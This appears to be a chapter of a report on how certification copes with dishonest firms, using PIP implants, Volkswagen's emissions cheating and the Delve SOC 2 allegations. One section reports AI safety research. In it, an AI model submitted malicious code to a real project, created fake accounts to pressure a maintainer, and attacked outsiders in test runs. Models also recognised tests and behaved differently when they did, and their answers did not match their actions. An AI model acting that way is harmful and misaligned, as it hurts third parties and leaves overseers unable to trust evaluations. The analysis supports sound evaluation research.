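Honest companies can pass an automated check despite faults it doesn't cover, but certification also has to cope with dishonest companies. The French manufacturer PIP filled breast implants with unapproved silicone while a certifier approved its quality system, and its founder was convicted of fraud. Volkswagen pleaded guilty after selling diesel cars that controlled their exhaust properly only in the laboratory. In March 2026, anonymous accusers alleged that Delve, a US start-up, had faked evidence and conclusions for its customers' security audits. Delve denies the allegations.

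### PIP's breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) had approval for implants filled with a medical silicone gel, but it filled many of them with a cheaper industrial gel. Inspectors from the French regulator discovered this in March 2010 and stopped sales. By then several hundred thousand women worldwide had PIP implants. A court in Marseille convicted the founder, Jean-Claude Mas, in 2013.

EU law puts breast implants in the highest risk class of medical devices, so PIP needed a notified body. It was free to choose one and picked TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company. Under the procedure PIP used, the notified body examines the product's design file, audits the manufacturer's quality system, inspects the premises and returns periodically. According to the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017), TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and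 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It never inspected PIP's business records or ordered an inspection of the implants.

The paperwork could be in order because it described a product that PIP had approval to make. Mas told police that his staff hid evidence of the unapproved gel before the visits. A laboratory could have exposed the fraud by analysing the gel in a finished implant. An auditor might have exposed it by comparing the amount of approved silicone PIP bought with the number of implants it sold.

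Elisabeth Schmitt, who received PIP implants in Germany in December 2008 and had them removed in 2012, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that the delivery notes and invoices would have exposed PIP. Two German courts rejected her claim. The appeal court held that certification is not meant to protect patients, and that regular announced visits were enough as long as nothing looked suspicious. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then asked the EU's Court of Justice what the medical devices directive required.

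In *Schmitt* (C-219/15, 2017), the CJEU held that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read business records. The directive provided only that they "may" visit unannounced and carry out tests. But the Court found that this discretion had limits, because a body free to ignore every warning sign could not do its job. Notified bodies therefore had a duty "to be alert". If there was evidence that a device might not comply, they had to take all the steps necessary to find out whether the certificate could remain in force.

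Unlike the German appeal court, the Court also said that the purpose of the procedure was to protect patients. It left the question of when a negligent notified body has to compensate them to national law.

The weakness of the duty to be alert is that a certifier may never find anything that triggers it if it doesn't check the manufacturer's storeroom or invoices, which is where the evidence against PIP was.

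National courts reached different results. The German Federal Court rejected Schmitt's claim in June 2017. In France, the Court of Cassation overturned a ruling in TÜV Rheinland's favour in October 2018, and the Paris Court of Appeal held in May 2021 that the company had been negligent. TÜV Rheinland argued that it had met its obligations and that PIP had deceived it too. PIP did deceive it, but an assessor that can detect problems only when manufacturers are honest gives patients limited protection.

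Legislators dealt with the problem more directly than the courts did. In 2013 the European Commission recommended unannounced audits, and a new medical devices regulation made them compulsory from May 2021.

| Check by the notified body | 1993 directive | 2017 regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Audit of the quality system | Periodically | At least once a year |
| Unannounced audit | Allowed | At least once every five years |
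| Tests on samples of the product | Allowed where necessary | Required at unannounced audits, with some exceptions |
| Comparison of materials bought with devices made | Not mentioned | Part of surveillance for the highest risk class, where appropriate |

The last row closely matches the PIP case, in which there was an outside assessor and a quality system but no inspection of the product.

PIP shows that an audit of the quality system can miss what a test of the product would find. This matters for the AI Act because notified bodies will rely heavily on quality management there too, although they will not assess hiring tools. After certification, Annex VII requires periodic audits of the quality management system, during which the notified body "may" test the AI system again. The old medical devices directive used the same word.

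The nursing tool's provider could easily copy PIP. It could use an expensive language model to get good results for its technical file, then serve hospitals with a cheaper one. Every document would still accurately describe the tool that was tested. The spot check suggested earlier for the technical file would catch this if the assessor tested the version that hospitals use and the provider couldn't tell which applications were the test. The calculator method would also work, since the model supplier's invoices should roughly match the number of applications processed.

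### Volkswagen's diesel cars

To approve a car, a laboratory runs it on rollers while a driver follows a fixed pattern of speeds and instruments measure the exhaust. The pattern is fixed, as benchmark questions are, so that results from different cars can be compared. As a result, car designers know exactly what the test looks like.

Volkswagen's engineers used that knowledge to get round the US limit on nitrogen oxides, gases that damage the lungs. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reported in September 2015 that software in the car monitored the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. In a test on rollers, the wheels turn but nobody steers. When the readings matched a test, the software ran the engine with full emission controls. Otherwise it switched to settings that weakened those controls, and emissions rose to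 between 10 and 40 times the permitted level.

Engineers at West Virginia University, not the EPA, discovered the gap. In 2013 they put portable analysers in three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads in California and beyond. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit, or roughly 0.6 to 1.5 grams per kilometre, and a Volkswagen Passat emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. Both had met the limit when tested on rollers. The third car, a BMW, generally stayed at or below the limit on the road, so the limit was achievable.

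This finding didn't yet prove that Volkswagen had cheated. The company blamed technical problems and recalled cars at the end of 2014, but California's regulator tested them again and found that emissions were still too high. Volkswagen admitted to using the software in September 2015, after regulators made clear that they would not approve its next diesel models without an explanation. The affected engines were in about 11 million cars worldwide. In 2017 Volkswagen pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States.

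A car can also perform worse on the road than in the laboratory without any deception. In 2014 the International Council on Clean Transportation, the research group that had commissioned the West Virginia study, published road results for 15 new diesel cars from several manufacturers. On average they emitted about seven times the European limit. Europe's laboratory test at the time was short, with slow acceleration and little high-speed driving, and manufacturers optimised their cars for it. A developer may similarly tune a model on questions resembling a public benchmark without breaking any rule.

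In 2017 Europe added the missing safeguard, a road test that cars take in addition to the laboratory test. A technician attaches an analyser to the exhaust, and someone drives the car through ordinary traffic for 90 to 120 minutes, with about a third of the distance each in town, on country roads and on the motorway. Because no two trips are the same, software can't detect the road test by its speed pattern.

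The price of a realistic test is that results vary with the traffic, the weather and the driver. Portable analysers are also less precise than laboratory ones. The EU allowed for this with a conformity factor, which multiplies the laboratory limit of 80 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre:

| New car types approved from | Conformity factor | Permitted on the road (mg/km) |
|---|---|---|
| September 2017 | 2.1 | 168 |
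| January 2020 | 1.43 | 114 |
| September 2023 | 1.1 | 88 |

Paris, Brussels and Madrid challenged the factor of 2.1 in court as an unlawful weakening of the limit. They won in 2018, but the Court of Justice overturned that decision in 2022, ruling that the cities had no right to bring the case. Their complaint was reasonable, since 168 is more than twice the limit of 80. Still, a binding road limit of 168 was a great improvement on average road emissions of around 560 (7 × 80), and the margin has shrunk as the equipment has improved.

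Road tests before approval don't detect changes a manufacturer makes to the software later. Since September 2020, member states have therefore had to make yearly checks on a number of cars already on the market. The Commission can also run its own tests and fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 per car.

### AI models that recognise tests

AI models can also recognise tests, without being programmed to do so. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, a post by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026), examines a case where this difficulty arose. In July 2026, during a test of hacking skills, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person in charge into accepting it. No harm resulted.

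To find out how common this behaviour was, the institute tested eight models on 100 simulated hacking challenges, each with a permitted target, and counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the exercise. The full report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), found that Mythos 5 did so in 60 per cent of runs. Three newer Claude models did so in 1 per cent, 0.3 per cent and none.

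The drop may be a safety improvement, but the newer Claude models also wrote much more often in their reasoning that the challenge might be a test of their conduct. Mythos 5 did this in only 2 per cent of runs. The researchers therefore can't tell how much of the drop comes from better training and how much from models noticing the test and behaving accordingly.

Suspicion that a test is fake can also make a model behave worse. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked outsiders in 32 per cent of runs, and in 89 per cent it stated that its tools' responses were fabricated. If it believed that nobody could be hurt, it might attack less often in real use. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence anyway, partly because some models state that they are in a simulation even when they are in real use. Mythos 5 made this mistake in the July incident.

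Anthropic's own figures show the same trend. During safety audits, Anthropic examines its models' internal workings for cases in which a model treats the situation as a test and lets that affect a choice. According to figures quoted by cheema (2026) in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, this happened in 43 per cent of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. The post criticises Anthropic for publishing how often this occurs but little about whether it makes the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, readers don't know in which direction to correct the audit results.

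The comparison with Volkswagen is limited, because its engineers wrote software to deceive regulators, and there is no evidence that AI developers want their models to behave better under test than in ordinary use. Anthropic's published principles for Claude ask it to behave the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested. Anyone relying on the test results still has a similar problem in both cases, because good behaviour under test may not carry over to ordinary use.

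Whether a model recognises a test matters much more when the test measures conduct, such as whether the model respects limits or leaves its overseers in control, than when it measures ability. A model that recognises a set of mathematics questions still has to solve them, although it could do badly on purpose.

An experiment by Järviniemi and colleagues is directly relevant to benchmarks made of questions, because a model's answers did not match its actions. Models working on long tasks write themselves summaries of their progress. The researchers took Mythos 5's summary from just before its attack, inserted facts showing that the target was a real person with no part in the exercise, and let the model continue with simulated tools. With about four such facts, Mythos 5 usually answered correctly, when asked directly, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With 16 facts,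 it still attacked in every run. After the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Mythos 5 would have scored well on a benchmark that consisted only of direct questions about attacking strangers. COMPL-AI's disclosure test also consists of direct questions, so it has the same weakness.

For an AI system, the equivalent of a road test is evidence from real use. Each month, the provider of the nursing tool could have recruiters read 200 applications that the tool has already processed, without seeing its decisions, and compare the tool's recall with the figure in the technical file. If the samples give a much lower figure, the tool might have recognised the benchmark, the provider might have tuned it too closely to the benchmark, or the applicants might have changed. The reason hardly matters at first, because in each case the figure in the file no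 longer describes what the hospital is using.

### SOC 2 reports

A hospital that sends applicants' data to a software company wants to know that the data will be safe. In the United States, the company usually provides a SOC 2 report. An accounting firm examines the company's security controls and gives an opinion on them. One such control is how the company removes the access of staff who leave. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) writes the criteria. Every report covers security, and the company can add availability, confidentiality, processing integrity and privacy.

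A Type 1 SOC 2 report covers whether a company's controls are suitably designed on a given date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually three to twelve months, and is much more useful. If the company promises to remove departing staff's access within a day, the auditor of a Type 2 report picks some people who left and checks when each lost access. A SOC 2 report is an opinion with supporting detail, not a certificate, although companies often advertise it as one.

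Many companies now prepare for a SOC 2 audit with software that connects to their cloud accounts and staff records, automatically checks things like whether every laptop has an encrypted disk, and files the results under the relevant criteria. Automated testing works well here because whether a disk is encrypted has a definite answer. It also saves staff from collecting hundreds of screenshots. The auditor still has to decide whether the evidence is genuine and sufficient, and write the conclusions.

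### The allegations against Delve

Delve sells such a platform. Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar left MIT in 2023 to build it, and the company reached a valuation of $300 million with support from the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). In March 2026 the anonymous writer DeepDelver published a long attack on the company, titled *Delve* (2026), alleging that it produced fake evidence and wrote auditors' conclusions, which audit firms then approved without real checks.

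| Allegation | Delve's public response |
|---|---|
| Delve produced evidence of security measures that customers had not taken | The posts mix "fabricated claims, cherry-picked screenshots, and data taken out of context" |
| Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions | Delve does not generate the audit reports |
| Customers' reports were almost identical | The reports share standard industry templates |
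| Delve told customers they were fully compliant while skipping major requirements | Its document templates are only a starting point |

The claim about identical reports rests on a leaked spreadsheet with links to hundreds of customers' draft reports. The compliance website ComplianceHub gives the number of SOC 2 reports as "493 or 494". Development Corporate, another trade site, writes that 99.8 per cent of 494 reports contained the same standard text, including the same grammatical errors. Since 493 is 99.8 per cent of 494, the percentage is probably the share of reports that contained the text, not a measure of how similar the reports were.

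On its own, this is weaker evidence than it sounds, because genuine SOC 2 reports also share a lot of wording. The criteria are the same for everyone, and auditors use set phrases for their opinions. A mistake in a template will appear in every document made from it. The description of the company's systems and the results of the auditor's tests should differ between reports. Proof that someone had written those results before an auditor saw any evidence would be far more serious than a repeated spelling mistake, and Delve's explanation about templates would not account for it.

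The Tech reported that the founders answered in a video on 3 April, calling the posts a "coordinated smear campaign" and their author "a malicious actor, not a whistleblower". Y Combinator had by then dropped the company, a decision Kocalar described as "parting ways". Some well-known customers, including the software company Lovable, announced that they were moving to competitors, according to an Inc. newsletter.

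TechCrunch reported on 4 April, according to a summary by Observatorio Global UDLAP, that Delve was removing substandard audit firms from its network and offering customers free repeat audits and security tests. Kaushik said the company "grew too fast and fell short" of its own standards, which admits poor quality but not fraud. No court or regulator appears to have made a finding on the allegations, and neither the accelerator's decision nor the customers' departures can substitute for one.

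If the allegations are true, the process lacked an independent assessor. Part of the dispute is over who that was supposed to be. Chio (2026), in *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How*, calls Delve a SOC 2 auditor, whereas Delve's defence depends on its being a software company whose customers get their reports from separate audit firms. A company may collect the evidence or judge it, but if it does both, an outside firm's signature adds no independent assurance.

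Customers may face consequences for a flawed certification even if they didn't know about the flaws. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that liability may fall on the companies that relied on it. Suppose the nursing tool's provider showed a hospital a SOC 2 report that described controls the provider didn't have, and then lost the applicants' data. The provider would have to explain the false description, but the hospital would also have to explain to the applicants why it had trusted the report.

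### Who chooses and pays the assessor

A formally independent assessor may still lose a client by being strict, and it knows this. TÜV Rheinland had no stake in PIP, and the audit firms that signed reports for Delve's customers were separate companies. But PIP chose TÜV Rheinland as its notified body and paid it. Carmakers in Europe could also choose which member state's authority would approve a model, and approval is valid throughout the EU.

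A platform that recommends auditors to its customers can increase the pressure on those auditors. An audit firm can survive losing one client over a critical report, but if most of its clients come from a single platform, it has a reason to accept that platform's evidence without many questions. The same pressure could arise with the AIUC-1 certificate, because AIUC both runs the technical tests and accredits the auditors.

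The economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. For a random group of factories, auditors were assigned by lottery and paid a fixed fee from a common fund, and other engineers repeated some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report a factory as within the limit when it wasn't. These factories also cut their pollution, presumably because they expected the auditors to report honestly.

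The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much each one contributed. Measuring smoke from a chimney is also easier than judging a hiring tool. Repeating a sample of measurements is probably the easiest part of the experiment to copy. For a SOC 2 report, a second auditor could recheck ten of the departed employees. Delve's offer of free repeat audits would be worth more to its customers if somebody other than Delve chose the auditors.
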